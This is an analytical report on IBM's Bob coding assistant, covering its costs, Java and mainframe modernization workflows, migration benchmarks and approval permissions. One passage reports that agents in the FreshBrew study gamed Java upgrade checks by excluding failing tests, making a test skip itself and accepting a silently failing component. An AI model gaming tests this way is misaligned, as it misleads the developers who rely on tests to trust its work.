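The most specific figures come from users' complaints on IBM's community forum in spring 2026. In a post titled *BOB Coins consuming*, a user named Salvatore described connecting Bob to an IBM i server through MCP and asking which commands users with limited permissions may run. He called the answer "fantastic", but it used 2.26 Bobcoins, which came to $1.13 at Pro's original price and would be about $0.90 now. A Pro user could ask roughly 22 such questions a month.

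Santiago Cardoso Geller, a technical lead at OpenPass, replied to Salvatore that he had used $20 of credit in two hours while analyzing a program through MCP. He said the same budget lasted a month with Claude, though he praised the quality of Bob's analysis. In IBM Community's *Bob Coin usage faster than the preview* (2026), one user expected 40 Bobcoins to last five or six hours when working through MCP, and another had used up 40 in less than a day of coding. At the first user's rate, Ultra's 1,000 Bobcoins would last roughly 125 to 150 hours, or most of a working month, and Pro's 50 would last less than a day.

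These reports probably overstate the usual cost. People with ordinary bills rarely post about them on forums, and several of the complaints concern MCP, which adds tool descriptions to every request. The reports also predate version 2, whose tool calls use fewer tokens. But they come from people doing real work, and IBM hasn't offered a measured cost range for common jobs to compare them with.

In February, a forum member equated 160 Bobcoins with 80 million tokens in IBM Community's *IBM BOB subscription pricing and signup* (2026). At that rate, one Bobcoin would be worth 500,000 tokens, and Salvatore's answer would have used 1.13 million, about as many as sending a 28,000-token conversation to the model 40 times. That seems like a lot for one simple question, so the conversion may have been wrong or out of date, or Bob may have used a model with a higher rate.

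Several users have asked for a cost estimate before Bob starts. Roger Nassar suggested on the forum that Bob could show one when it requests approval, so that users could try a different prompt if the price looked too high. The third request of 11 August, IBM Ideas Portal's *Provide an estimated Bob Coins cost before running a task* (2026), proposes a rough range that Bob would refine once the scope of the job was clear. Bob cannot forecast the cost exactly, because the number of turns depends on what the model finds and how often it fails, but a warning that a task may use a fifth of the monthly allowance would still be useful.

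In IBM Community's *Need help troubleshooting Bob Coins returns* (2026), a user who had spent an hour getting unusable results wanted a refund of their Bobcoins. Jack Woehr, a consultant, replied "FAT CHANCE" and compared Bob to a slot machine, but said that version 2 worked better. Woehr doesn't speak for IBM, so his reply isn't evidence of its refund policy.

### What managers can see

Any user can check the current total on a gauge in Bob's panel. Enterprise customers also get the Bobalytics dashboard, which IBM updated in August. It shows how much an organization uses Bob, how that use divides among models, and how its spending on Bob breaks down, according to *IBM Bob Gets Multi-Agent Muscle and a Cost Dashboard for Enterprise Coding*.

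The division of work among models is relevant to the customer requests because it suggests that managers can see how much work went to each model overall. An auditor, however, would want to know which model wrote a particular change. *The Rise of Multi-Model Engineering* could not confirm from IBM's public documents that customers get a record for each operation.

IBM advises customers not to infer much from total spending. It suggests looking for signs of waste, such as long conversations about small tasks, the same correction repeated many times, or background that a developer types every morning and could put in AGENTS.md. This is good advice, because a large bill may reflect a large and worthwhile job. To judge value, a manager would have to compare the Bobcoins used and the hours people spent on corrections with the changes the team accepted.

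### The claim of 40% lower spending

IBM claims on its product page that Bob can "reduce AI compute spend by ~40%" by routing each task to the right model and cutting overuse, rework and inefficient execution. The page gives no baseline or measurement method, so the figure means little on its own.

Suppose a company ran everything on one expensive model. If a router sends half of that work to a model at a fifth of the price, spending falls to 50% + 10% = 60% of its former level, a saving of 40%. The claim is therefore quite plausible against that baseline. But if developers already sent a quarter of the work to the cheaper model themselves, they were spending 80% of what the expensive model alone would cost, and the router saves them only 25%. If they already sent half, the router saves them nothing.

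It is also unclear whether a cheaper model saves the customer money. It reduces IBM's costs directly, but the customer pays in Bobcoins and saves only if the task uses fewer of them. IBM's definition of a Bobcoin implies that the task should use fewer. The customer would still need to compare Bob's price with that of another tool for the same work, and the forum users who did so in the spring thought Bob was expensive.

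Results from other routers don't show whether Bob's routing saves money. RouteLLM, for example, chooses between a stronger and a cheaper model. Eisele cautions that the savings reported in its research paper apply to the paper's benchmarks and don't guarantee savings on a development task or a subscription.

A fair test would be to run Bob on the same set of jobs twice, once with the router and once with a single strong model, and compare the full cost of producing code that a reviewer accepts. IBM could easily do this, but customers of the hosted service can't because they can't turn the router off.

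## How does Bob upgrade Java applications?

When IBM launched version 2, it gave the example of an AI agent that is asked to "migrate this to Java 21" on two different days and may take different approaches and produce different results. This variation does little harm in a one-off job, but engineers at a bank with hundreds of Java applications would have to review and maintain hundreds of different solutions to the same problem.

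### Workflows and Premium Packages

IBM's solution is the workflow, a fixed sequence of steps that Bob can repeat. Ordinary automation, AI or a person performs each step. Automation can list the libraries a program depends on and run its tests. Complicated code changes need AI, and a person approves the strategy and reviews the changes before committing them. The workflow engine runs the steps, handles errors and keeps state so that later steps can use earlier results. In the Java package, for instance, Bob reuses one phase's output in later phases without analyzing the application again, according to IBM's *Overview*.

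Workflows should make Bob more predictable, but they can't make it fully repeatable. Bob should scan a project and apply the standard changes the same way on each run, but the model may write different code in the steps that need AI. IBM gives no figure for how similar the results of two runs are.

Each Premium Package gives Bob workflows, specialist knowledge and connections to related tools. Trial users can't add these packages. When version 2 came out, customers could run only the workflows that came with Bob or a package. IBM planned to let them write their own later.

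### Why companies stay on old versions

Java 8 came out in 2014, and many companies have put off replacing it because their applications already work. In *Java Modernization*, IBM's introduction to the Java package, Talekar and Taylor explain that newer versions remove internal functions that some applications rely on, and that an upgrade often forces changes to libraries and frameworks too. The original programmers may have left, and testing can take weeks.

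Talekar and Taylor write that much of enterprise Java still runs on Java 8 or older, but Datadog's *State of Java* (2026) suggests that old versions are less common. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found Java 8 in only 7% of the production services it studied and Java 11 in 9%. Bob's upgrade workflow starts from those two versions. Java 21 was the most common, at 40%. Datadog's customers may keep their software more up to date than a typical bank does, so old Java could be more common elsewhere.

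Datadog also found that services on newer versions respond faster. On the median Java 8 service, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 230 milliseconds, compared with 64 on the median Java 21 service. Among services using Spring, a popular Java framework, the figures were 333 and 61. However, Datadog didn't measure the same services before and after an upgrade, and teams that keep Java current may also write faster code.

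An old version of Java isn't necessarily insecure, because Oracle has committed to supporting Java 8 until at least 2030, but many teams don't install the patches. The median Java 11 service was ten releases behind, or about two and a half years.

### One upgrade from Java 8 to Java 21

According to IBM's *Prerequisites*, an application must already compile with Maven or Gradle, the two main tools for building Java programs, before an upgrade such as Java 8 to Java 21. Some old applications would not meet this requirement, for example because the team has lost the only working build setup. The developer should also back up the application and create a separate branch for the work.

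The developer starts the workflow from Bob's chat panel, and an automated scan checks the project's build tool, modules, Java version and frameworks. The scan could miss a library that someone copied onto the server by hand and never declared in the build files.

Bob then proposes several upgrade routes, such as Java 8 to 17 or straight to 21, and gives each a difficulty rating and a list of likely problems. The ratings are estimates, so Talekar and Taylor advise running this assessment on a single module before committing to a target version.

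Next, the developer chooses how to upgrade the application. One important decision is whether to move to newer versions of Java's enterprise libraries, whose package names start with `jakarta` instead of `javax`. The application would then have to use the new names throughout, and any older library that still depends on `javax` may stop working. A developer who doesn't know the application well could easily approve the wrong plan.

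OpenRewrite makes the first code changes automatically. It applies "recipes", fixed rules for making the same kind of edit across thousands of files. Talekar and Taylor say recipes get an upgrade 40–50% of the way in practice, but they don't specify whether they mean edits, files or hours of work. Recipes can't handle problems that nobody has written a rule for.

Bob then compiles the project. Automation groups the errors in the log by cause, which helps because one missing function can produce hundreds of messages. The model proposes fixes one module at a time, and Bob compiles again. IBM instructs the model never to comment out code or move files to make the program compile, and never to switch between `javax` and `jakarta` without telling the developer. The model must also ask for approval before it changes a dependency. These rules are sensible, since the easiest way to remove an error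 is to remove the feature that causes it. The model may not follow them, however, so the developer still has to check its changes.

Once the program compiles, Bob runs the tests and the model works on any failures. An agent can also cheat at this stage. When May, Misra and colleagues (2025) tested other AI agents on Java upgrades in *FreshBrew*, one agent told the build tool to leave out two failing tests, and another rewrote a test so that it would skip itself on newer versions of Java. In a third case, an important business component failed to load, but the application caught and logged the error, so the test passed and the agent accepted the result. Talekar and Taylor don't mention excluded or skipped tests in their list of guardrails.

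Finally, the developer reviews the changes, using the diagrams, task summaries and record of costs that Bob produces. The main danger is that an upgrade can change thousands of files, and few people read that many carefully. Committing the recipes' edits separately would let a reviewer skim those and concentrate on what the model wrote.

### The rest of the Java package

Talekar and Taylor describe four more workflows. *Workflows*, a page in IBM's documentation for Bob, covers all of them except the one for security.

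The Liberty workflow moves an application from the traditional version of WebSphere, IBM's server software for Java, to Liberty, a lighter version that starts faster and uses less memory. The developer first runs a separate IBM tool, the Application Modernization Accelerator, which lists the changes needed, with guidance for each. Bob passes that guidance to the model so that it can apply known fixes. Bob then starts the application on Liberty, reads the server's log for errors and sends a few requests to check that it responds. A response shows only that the application is running; a claims system, for example, could still return the wrong payment. IBM's expertise should help more here than in an ordinary Java upgrade, because IBM makes both servers.

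Another workflow replaces old web interfaces, built with technologies such as JSP and Struts, with modern ones in React or Angular. Bob first writes an inventory of the application's pages, forms, validation rules and data flows. It then turns the old server code into services that a new interface can call, leaves the database code alone, and builds the new pages. Bob never runs the application in this workflow, so the developer has to run it after each phase and confirm that it works. The inventory is the weak point. If it omits an insurance application's rule that every claim needs a policy number, for example, the new form may accept claims without one.

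The security workflow looks for libraries with known vulnerabilities, using build output and standard scanning tools. Often, updating the library is enough to fix the problem. If the newer version works differently, the model also has to change the code that calls it, and Bob rebuilds the application to check the result.

### Why the agent's own tests are weak evidence

The remaining workflow writes tests, since old applications often have few. Bob first writes a strategy document that lists the modules to cover and the testing tools to use. It then writes tests for the parts the developer selects, runs them, and fixes failures until all the tests pass. JaCoCo, a standard tool, measures coverage, the share of the code that the tests run.

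Test coverage measures which lines of code the tests ran, not whether they checked the results properly. When a model writes a test, it tends to infer the expected result from the code itself. Suppose the insurer's old application rounded payments down to the nearest cent, and the upgrade accidentally makes it round up. If Bob writes a test after the upgrade, it will probably treat rounding up as correct, and the test will pass despite the error.

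In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often such tests require faulty behavior. They inserted faults into 145 past changes to three Python projects and had a language model write tests for the changed code. Depending on the project, 8–17% of the tests required the faulty behavior, while only 2.4–4.8% revealed a fault. Most of the others gave the same result on the faulty and correct code. A test that requires a fault also fails when somebody later repairs it, which makes the repair look like a new bug.

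These figures may not apply directly to Bob. The projects weren't in Java, nobody reviewed the tests, and the researchers chose faults that existing tests had missed. The problem is widespread, though. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, also warns that generated tests can match the behavior of faulty code and therefore pass.

Tests are more useful if Bob writes them before the upgrade, as Talekar and Taylor recommend for applications with few tests. The tests then record how the old version behaved, including its bugs. If they pass unchanged on the new version, that is some evidence that its behavior stayed the same. The developer has to make sure that Bob doesn't rewrite the tests during the upgrade. Unit tests can still miss failures that appear only when the whole application runs, because they check small pieces of a program, often with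 stand-ins for the database and other services.

### How often agents complete a version upgrade

May and colleagues tested other agents on the kind of upgrade that Bob's main Java workflow performs, using 228 open-source projects that worked on Java 8 but not on Java 17. They counted an upgrade as a success only if the project compiled, passed all its original tests, and lost no more than five percentage points of test coverage. The coverage limit was meant to catch agents that deleted code or tests.

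The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, upgraded 52.3% of the projects to Java 17 and 49.8% to Java 21. Without the coverage condition, its score for Java 17 would have been 63.2%, so about one in six of its apparent successes had lost too much coverage. All the models did worse on projects with more code and more dependencies, which suggests they would have trouble with large business applications.

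OpenRewrite alone got 54.4% of the projects to compile on Java 17, but only 7% passed their tests. The researchers had chosen difficult projects, and OpenRewrite's makers don't intend it to finish an upgrade unaided, but the result still shows why Bob needs more than OpenRewrite's recipes.

*MigrationBench*, from Amazon, includes a selection of 300 projects to upgrade from Java 8 to Java 17. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 71.67% of them when it had to change only what the new version required, and on 53.33% when it also had to update the libraries to their latest major versions. For the harder task, Amazon Science's *Leaderboard* compares an agent alone with a "hybrid" approach, which presumably adds rule-based tools, much as Bob does. Both succeeded equally often, but the hybrid needed 11% fewer calls to the model. This suggests that rule-based tools save money but don't raise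 the success rate, although it is a single comparison with one model.

The best results on both benchmarks come from models released in 2025, so today's models would probably score higher. *JMigBench* (2026) is less relevant to Bob because it tests individual functions rather than whole projects.

### ScarfBench and changing frameworks

Replacing an application's framework is harder than a version upgrade, which usually keeps the framework and therefore most of the program's structure. A framework handles basic tasks such as processing web requests and storing data, and the application's code has to follow its conventions. In one example from *ScarfBench* (Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues, 2026), three lines of code in the Spring framework become a 14-line class in another framework, Jakarta EE. A programmer also has to write database queries that Spring had generated and move settings into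 separate files. Some of those files refer to Java code by name, and the compiler doesn't check that the names match.

ScarfBench, which researchers at IBM and two universities published in May 2026, tests how well agents convert Java applications from one framework to another. Java experts wrote each of its 34 applications in three frameworks: Spring, Jakarta EE and Quarkus. Twenty-nine focus on a single layer, such as data storage, and the other five are complete. Converting every application from each framework to the other two gives 204 tasks. The agent's version has to compile, then deploy (start up on a server), then pass tests of what a user or another program would see. If it fails to compile or deploy, it scores zero on the tests.

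The table shows the results in percent for agents that received a set of skills, meaning guidance and tool descriptions divided into separate files.

| Agent and model | Single-layer: compiled | Deployed | Tests passed | Whole application: compiled | Deployed | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 93 | 28 | 7 | 87 | 40 | 12 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87 | 61 | 15 | 53 | 7 | 0 |
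| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 79 | 52 | 14 | 27 | 10 | 2 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 72 | 52 | 14 | 57 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen CLI, Qwen3.5 | 74 | 36 | 11 | 50 | 10 | 3 |

Gemini CLI did best on the single-layer applications, passing 15.3% of tests, and Claude Code did best on whole applications, passing 12.2%. Only one of the 204 tasks produced a version that passed every test. Claude Code got 87% of the whole applications to compile, but fewer than half of those started. According to IBM's announcement, *ScarfBench* tests behavior because code that compiles may not start, or may work differently from the original.

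The skills are relevant to Bob because its Premium Packages also supply expert guidance. Without skills, Gemini CLI compiled only 17% of the single-layer applications and passed 2% of the tests. But Claude Code passed more single-layer tests without skills (12%) than with them (7%). Pavuluri and colleagues concluded that skills did more to help agents produce code that runs than code that works correctly.

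Jakarta EE was the hardest target, with a 2% pass rate, compared with 12% for Spring and 14% for Quarkus. More than half of the Jakarta EE attempts didn't compile.

The scores are low partly because the rules were strict. Each agent had one attempt per task, and a single configuration mistake could fail an otherwise good conversion. For four of the five agents, network or infrastructure problems were the most common cause of test failures on the single-layer applications, so the business logic may sometimes have been correct. The models tested are also no longer the newest. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 67.7% on Vals AI's *Code Migration*, but that benchmark tests translation between programming languages, so the scores aren't comparable.

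The five agents didn't include Bob, although most of the paper's authors worked at IBM. The results also have little bearing on Bob's version upgrades, which usually keep the same framework. They are more relevant to the workflow for old web interfaces, in which Bob may rebuild the server code in Spring Boot or Quarkus.

*Herding Ducks with IBM Bob* (Grimstad, 2026) describes one user's framework change with Bob and the Java package. Grimstad, who has free access to Bob through IBM Champions, had it recreate Spring Pet Clinic, a sample application that ScarfBench also uses, in Jakarta EE, change every "pet" to "duck", and use a different database. By Grimstad's account, the result worked and used 100 Bobcoins, worth $20 to $50 at November prices, depending on the plan. Bob used the last 22 trying to run the application on another server, where it got stuck on a library problem with Java 27.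 Bob tended to choose older, stable versions, and Grimstad had to push it towards newer ones, but thought its caution made sense in a package for upgrading business software.

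## How does Bob work on IBM i and mainframe code?

Programmers have published enormous amounts of Java for language models to learn from, but far less of the code that runs on IBM's machines. Much of the mainframe code is in COBOL, a business language from around 1960, or in PL/I or assembler. Job scripts tell the mainframe which programs to run, in what order and on which files. The main language on IBM i servers is RPG, which IBM designed to produce business reports.

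Companies often want to keep their IBM i and mainframe programs. In RedMonk's *Bob for IBM Z* (2026), an interview sponsored by IBM, IBM's Rich Larin says mainframe customers love COBOL because it suits huge volumes of transactions, but have lacked modern tools for it. IBM's packages for the two platforms are therefore mainly for understanding and changing old code, although the mainframe package can also translate COBOL into Java.

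### Why this code is hard for a language model

Most mainframe applications sit in companies' private repositories. As a result, a general-purpose model may write code that looks correct but breaks the rules of IBM's database or transaction software, according to IBM's July 2026 guide *Context at mainframe scale*.

The names in the code are often hard to understand. Mikhaleva imagines a bank's interest program with a variable called CSTNM. It probably means "customer name", but the man who chose it has retired, and the only comment he left is "do not change". Other names are harder to guess, such as C-M and M-CAP, which Muschal, Dangeville and Liesche give as examples in *Bob meets the mainframe*, IBM's announcement of the mainframe package.

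RPG also leaves a lot unstated. Ma and Rowe explain in *Working with IBM i with IBM Bob* that older programs use switches numbered from 1 to 99 where a modern program would use named conditions. A program may also take its field types from the database file's definition instead of declaring them itself. If a company lengthens one field from 10 digits to 12, the change affects every program that uses the file, and often nobody has a list of those programs.

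Finally, an application can have too much code for Bob to read at once. One that Muschal and colleagues describe has 233 programs and over 20 megabytes of code. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 5 million tokens, more than 18 times Bob's context window.

IBM's researchers tested how well models answer questions about long COBOL programs, using public code that calculates Medicare payments to hospitals (Maharaj, Menon and colleagues, 2026, *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*). When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could choose from four answers, it got 98.4% right with 32,000 tokens of code and 94% with 512,000. When it had to write its own answer, those scores fell to 62.3% and 32%. The lower scores are more relevant to Bob because a developer asking it a question doesn't supply four possible answers.

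Maharaj and colleagues suggest that models have seen too little COBOL, but their results don't establish this. The questions differed between languages, and the same model answered only 53.1% of the Python questions correctly at 32,000 tokens without answer options. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### Turning a mainframe's code into a database

IBM addresses the problem of scale with Z Understand, which does static analysis (it examines code without running it). Z Understand is installed on a server with access to all of a company's source code. Separate scanners read COBOL, PL/I, assembler, job scripts and the settings of the scheduling software that starts the jobs. Muschal and colleagues compare the process to compiling a program, except that it produces a database instead of something a computer can run.

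The database records which programs call each other, which files and tables they use, how data moves between variables, and in what order a program's steps can run. It can cover more than 10,000 programs. For smaller jobs, Bob can run the same scanners on just the code in a developer's workspace.

When a developer asks a question, Bob's model writes a query, runs it against the database, and reads only the source code that the results point to. IBM also supplies ready-made queries, but Bob can write its own because a broad question can break down into many smaller ones that nobody anticipated. Muschal and colleagues say this approach improves accuracy and consistency and uses fewer tokens, but they give no measurements.

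### Which programs write this customer field?

Suppose the bank wants to lengthen CSTNM from 20 characters to 40. It needs to find every program that writes to the field, because any it misses may still cut names off at 20. The table shows four made-up programs. All four share a separate file that declares CSTNM, so a program can use the customer record without containing the word "CSTNM".

| Program | What it does | Contains "CSTNM"? | Writes the field? |
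|---|---|---|---|
| PAYPRT | Copies CSTNM into a printed report | Yes | No |
| NEWCUST | Copies a newly typed name into CSTNM | Yes | Yes |
| MERGE01 | Copies one whole customer record over another | No | Yes |
| OLDFIX | Writes to the same storage through an older layout of the record | No | Yes |

A model that starts with a text search for "CSTNM" finds PAYPRT and NEWCUST. It can read both and correctly rule out PAYPRT, but it has no particular reason to open the other two. It might find them by also searching for the record's name, but its approach could change from one day to the next.

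A query can instead search for every instruction that writes to that storage, and repeating it gives the same answer. Z Understand tracks memory positions and COBOL's REDEFINES, which gives the same storage a second layout, so the query should return NEWCUST, MERGE01 and OLDFIX.

However, the model still has to write the right query. If it requests only the instructions that name CSTNM directly, the database will return only NEWCUST. That result matches the query but omits instructions that involve CSTNM indirectly, so a developer should check the query as well as the result.

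IBM's own evidence comes from the application with 233 programs. Muschal and colleagues asked an unnamed leading model which programs call a date utility, N991DATE. According to IBM's metadata, 30 do. The model first searched for ordinary calls and reported 13. After a prompt about dynamic calls, in which a variable holds the name of the program to call, it reported 29, missing a program whose file had a different name from the program. On another day it reported 31, including one that mentions N991DATE but never calls it.

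This example convincingly shows how text searches go wrong, but it covers only one question about one application, and IBM's own tool supplied the correct answer. It also doesn't measure how often Bob gets such questions right. Muschal and colleagues sensibly suggest that customers first try Z Understand on an application they already know well.

### What static analysis misses

Static analysis can follow a dynamic call if the called program's name appears somewhere in the code, but not if the name is only determined when the program runs. For example, a payment program might look up the right tax routine for each country in a database table, so the source code contains no link between the program and the routine.

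In-house tools that generate or rewrite code can also hide links. Customers can fill some of these gaps by listing the real targets of indirect calls or by adding scanners for their own languages, but someone has to know a hidden link exists before they can describe it.

Static analysis shows only what a program could do, so Bob can also use IBM's mainframe debugger to record which path the program took in a given run and what values its variables held. The recording helps find the cause of a particular error, but it is less useful for understanding the whole system, since a recording made in March won't include a routine that runs only at the end of the year.

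### Working out what the names mean

The mainframe package generates a data dictionary, a list of variables described in business terms. These descriptions are needed because a database can show where a variable goes without explaining what it is.

IBM gives the example of a program with two counters, WK10-QUDIS and WK10-QUDISP. The first adds up the distance flown by all pilots, while the second returns to zero for each new pilot. A model might guess that both hold distances and serve similar purposes, but the difference is clear from how the program uses them, and the dictionary records it.

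A large company's code may contain millions of variables, so the package ranks them by how much they affect the program's behavior. Muschal and colleagues say that describing the top 10–20 in each program "materially improves comprehension", but they don't say how they measured this. The software drops descriptions with low confidence scores, and developers can correct the rest.

A wrong description that gets past this review could mislead Bob in every later task that uses it. The dictionary also can't recover information that was never in the code. Bob might work out that CSTNM holds a name because the program prints it at the top of letters, but that wouldn't explain why a comment says "do not change".

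To make up for the shortage of public code, the package also gives Bob an index of IBM's manuals and reference material.

### Making changes on the mainframe

The package adds modes to Bob, including one for architects that lets Bob analyze and document programs but not change them, and another for writing and restructuring code. In an example from Muschal and colleagues, a developer at an insurer tells Bob to add a column to the motor policy table showing whether the vehicle is electric, apply the company's coding standards, and update every affected program. Bob uses the database to find those programs, makes a plan, and submits the changes for approval.

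Z Code Scan checks COBOL and PL/I code against fixed rules, without a language model, so it reports the same problems each time. Bob can then propose fixes. Developers can also use Bob to run builds on the mainframe and measure how much of the code their tests cover.

Translating COBOL into Java is the riskiest of these jobs. Muschal and colleagues point out that a mortgage calculation must give the same result in both languages, which may round numbers differently. The package models the structure of both versions and generates tests from the original program's behavior, but these tests can miss differences that appear only with unusual inputs.

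### Connecting Bob to an IBM i server

The IBM i package removes the need to copy source code off the server before Bob can work on it. Most IBM i developers keep their code there, in a storage area called QSYS, but the first version of Bob could work only with files on a developer's PC or in a Git repository. Developers had to export the code, edit it and copy it back, and IT Jungle reported that this frustrated early users. They also risked working on an outdated copy.

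Since 24 June 2026, the package has let Bob work directly on the server. Bob connects through the open-source extension Code for IBM i, using SSH, a standard method for secure remote access. According to IBM, Bob can then read, write and search source code, and run system commands and database queries.

With the connection, Bob can change an RPG program, compile it on the server, read any errors, correct the code and try again. Ma and Rowe, in *Premium Package for i is now available*, say test results also come back into the conversation. Without the connection, the developer had to do each step, so Bob's usual loop of editing and testing hardly worked on IBM i.

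IT Jungle counts about 40 skills and workflows and about 30 tools in the package. Some cover features that modern programmers rarely see, such as the RPG cycle, which reads a file one record at a time without a loop in the program. Bob can also search IBM i's documentation, which helps because commands differ between versions of the system.

### From fixed-form to free-form RPG

In older RPG, the position of a word on the line determines its meaning. The operation goes in columns 26–35, for instance, and the value it works on may go in columns 12–25. This made-up example adds a payment to a customer's balance:

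```
     C     CUSTNO        CHAIN     CUSTMAST                           90
     C                   IF        *IN90 = *OFF
     C                   EVAL      BALANCE = BALANCE + AMOUNT
     C                   UPDATE    CUSTREC
     C                   ENDIF
```

CHAIN looks up the customer's record. The 90 at the end of the line means that switch number 90 turns on if there is no such customer. The next line checks that the switch is off before the program changes the balance. Free-form RPG does the same thing like this:

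```
chain custno custmast;
if %found(custmast);
  balance += amount;
  update custrec;
endif;
```

The second version is much easier to read for someone who learned to program in Python or JavaScript. But the conversion also removed switch 90. If code 300 lines later checks that switch, perhaps to print a warning about an unknown customer, the new program would still compile but may never print the warning.

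Bob asks the developer questions as it converts a program. It can also replace RPG's record-by-record file access with SQL, the standard database language, and write tests for existing procedures. As with Java upgrades, the tests are most useful if Bob writes them before it converts the code. Ma and Rowe acknowledge that most companies can't justify the risk of rewriting old code that works. It probably makes more sense to convert a program that developers change every month than one that nobody has touched for ten years.

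### Databases, business rules and Understand

Many IBM i databases still use DDS, an older format that also depends on column positions. Bob can convert DDS definitions to DDL, the part of SQL that describes tables. The data can stay the same, but programs depend on the exact layout of each record, so a developer should check that the layout hasn't changed, or find and recompile the programs that use it.

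Bob can also draw a diagram of a database from the tables and links the server has on record. Ma and Rowe say this replaces guesswork, which is true if the database declares its links. But many old applications enforce links only in program code, so Bob would have to infer them.

Another workflow extracts business rules from code. Given a long RPG program, Bob might produce a statement such as "orders over $5,000 need a manager's approval unless the customer is a hospital". IBM says this makes companies less dependent on a few experts. The workflow should save a lot of reading, but someone who knows the business still has to decide whether the hospital exception is company policy, an old favor to one customer, or a mistake, because the code doesn't show which. IBM quotes Jack Henry, a banking software company that uses Bob to learn about its large RPG codebase.

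IBM introduced Understand, which it calls "a new application intelligence feature", on its IBM Bob blog on 6 October 2026. According to IT Jungle, the package had received two releases in two months by 9 November, with new features to help developers understand their applications. Judging by its name and purpose, Understand appears to be an IBM i counterpart to Z Understand. Such a tool would help developers find all the programs affected by lengthening a database field. It is unclear from IBM's short description whether Understand analyzes code in the same way as Z Understand.

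### How well agents rewrite old programs

Two independent tests give some idea of how well AI agents can translate old programs into a newer language. Neither tested Bob, and the agents had no equivalent of Z Understand.

The first is Vals AI's Code Migration benchmark, which has 40 source programs. Thirty are command-line tools that the agent must rewrite in four other modern languages, and ten are COBOL programs that it must rewrite in Java. Some of the COBOL programs are open-source, and others imitate business systems. The agent works offline and never sees the tests. A separate checker gives zero to any entry that cheats, for example by secretly running the original program.

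Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best overall score in October 2026, passing 69.83% of the hidden tests. The leaderboard gives each model's overall score and its score on the command-line tools. The COBOL programs count for a quarter of the total, so the COBOL score can be calculated from these two scores. The table shows the results for six models, in percent.

| Model | Overall | Command-line tools | COBOL to Java (calculated) |
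|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 70 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.2 | 67.6 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7 | 67.5 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.5 | 53.3 | 70 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.1 | 60.1 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.6 | 37.5 | 70 |

Four of the six models score almost exactly 70% on COBOL, although their scores on the command-line tools range from 37.5% to 69.8%. These four may pass nearly every test for seven of the programs and almost none for the other three. Those three may be unusually difficult, or their tests may be faulty. Either way, the COBOL score doesn't help much in judging which of the four is best. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the benchmark with version 1.1, which has revised tests.

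On the command-line tools, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to pass every test on any migration, and it did so on six of the 120. When GPT-6 Astra was in the lead, it passed at least half of the tests on 89 migrations. Nobody can run a payroll program that passes 70% of its tests until someone finds and fixes the remaining faults.

The second test used a real business system, a program for managing shopping malls that is more than 20 years old. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) tested whether Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, could rewrite 12 of the program's features in C#. The program uses Visual Basic 6, a language that Microsoft has discontinued. The agent had one attempt at each feature, without human help.

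Before the test, Alves, who maintains the program, listed 331 business rules and database operations in the old code. The agent's new versions reproduced 70% of them overall, with 92% for simple features, 81% for medium ones and 47% for the two most complex. A second engineer independently checked the business rules and agreed with Alves on 93% of them.

Of the 100 rules and operations that the agent got wrong, it left out 94 and wrote 6 incorrectly, even though it had access to all the relevant code. For example, when someone makes a purchase request, the old program emails a manager and holds the request until the manager approves it. The new program creates the request but never sends the email. The agent was also more likely to miss rules scattered around the code for the program's forms than rules gathered in one place.

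Twelve features from one program is a small sample, and the program was written in Visual Basic, not COBOL or RPG. A developer who reviewed the work and asked for corrections would also get better results than a single attempt produces. But old COBOL and RPG programs have plenty of scattered, unstated rules too, so an agent could easily make the same kind of mistake there.

Z Understand could help most with catching omissions, which are hard to notice when reading new code. If it can list every database operation in the old program, a developer can check that each one has a counterpart in the new version. This check may not catch a missing business rule, which can be as small as one condition in a database search. In the shopping mall program, the agent left out one such condition, which had kept invalid entries out of a list of brands.

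## What may Bob do without asking, and who controls it?

On IBM i, Bob can run commands and database queries on the server itself, so a mistake there can do more harm than a bad edit to a copy of the code. By default, a person has to approve anything Bob does that could change files or other systems. Developers can relax this default unless their employer prevents it. Other controls hide files from Bob, undo its edits and record its actions.

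### The default permissions

Since version 2, Bob has been able to read files, list folders and search code without approval. The table shows how it treats other actions, with the risk ratings from *Auto-approve*, IBM's documentation page on permissions.

| Action | Needs approval by default? | IBM's risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Read and search files | No | Medium |
| Create, edit or delete files | Yes | High |
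| Run commands | Yes | High |
| Use MCP tools | Yes | Medium to high |
| Activate a skill | Yes | Medium |
| Start a subagent | Yes | Low |

IBM made reading automatic so that Bob could gather information without stopping for approval. For the login timeout, Bob might make eight reads and searches, two edits and two test runs. By default, the developer would see four prompts, for the edits and test runs, instead of 12.

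Reading carries some risk too, because Bob sends what it reads to a language model, which usually runs on another company's servers. If Bob opens a settings file that contains a database password, it sends the password as well.

Some of IBM's lower risk ratings look optimistic. IBM rates switching modes as low-risk and says it doesn't affect system access, but switching from Ask to Agent gives the model tools for editing files and running commands. Those tools still need approval by default, so the switch is harmless only if the developer keeps the other defaults.

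### Widening the permissions

A developer can let Bob skip approval prompts for a whole group of actions, either for one task or for all new tasks. With auto-approval on for edits, Bob can create, change and delete files without asking.

Commands have a second safeguard. Even with auto-approval on, Bob runs a command without asking only if it begins with an entry on the developer's list of allowed commands. Listing `npm test` allows Bob to run the tests in a JavaScript project. Listing `git` is much riskier because it allows `git push`, which sends changes to a shared server, as well as `git status`, which only reports them. If Bob joins several commands, each one has to match the list.

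Developers can also list commands that Bob must never run. In IBM's *Approval settings*, a sample configuration for Bob Shell allows 15 commands, mostly for viewing files and their history, and forbids `rm`, the usual command for deleting files. A short list of allowed commands is safer than a long list of forbidden ones, since a program can delete files without using `rm`. Even allowing a test command can be risky, because if Bob can also edit files without approval, it can run any code it writes into a test.

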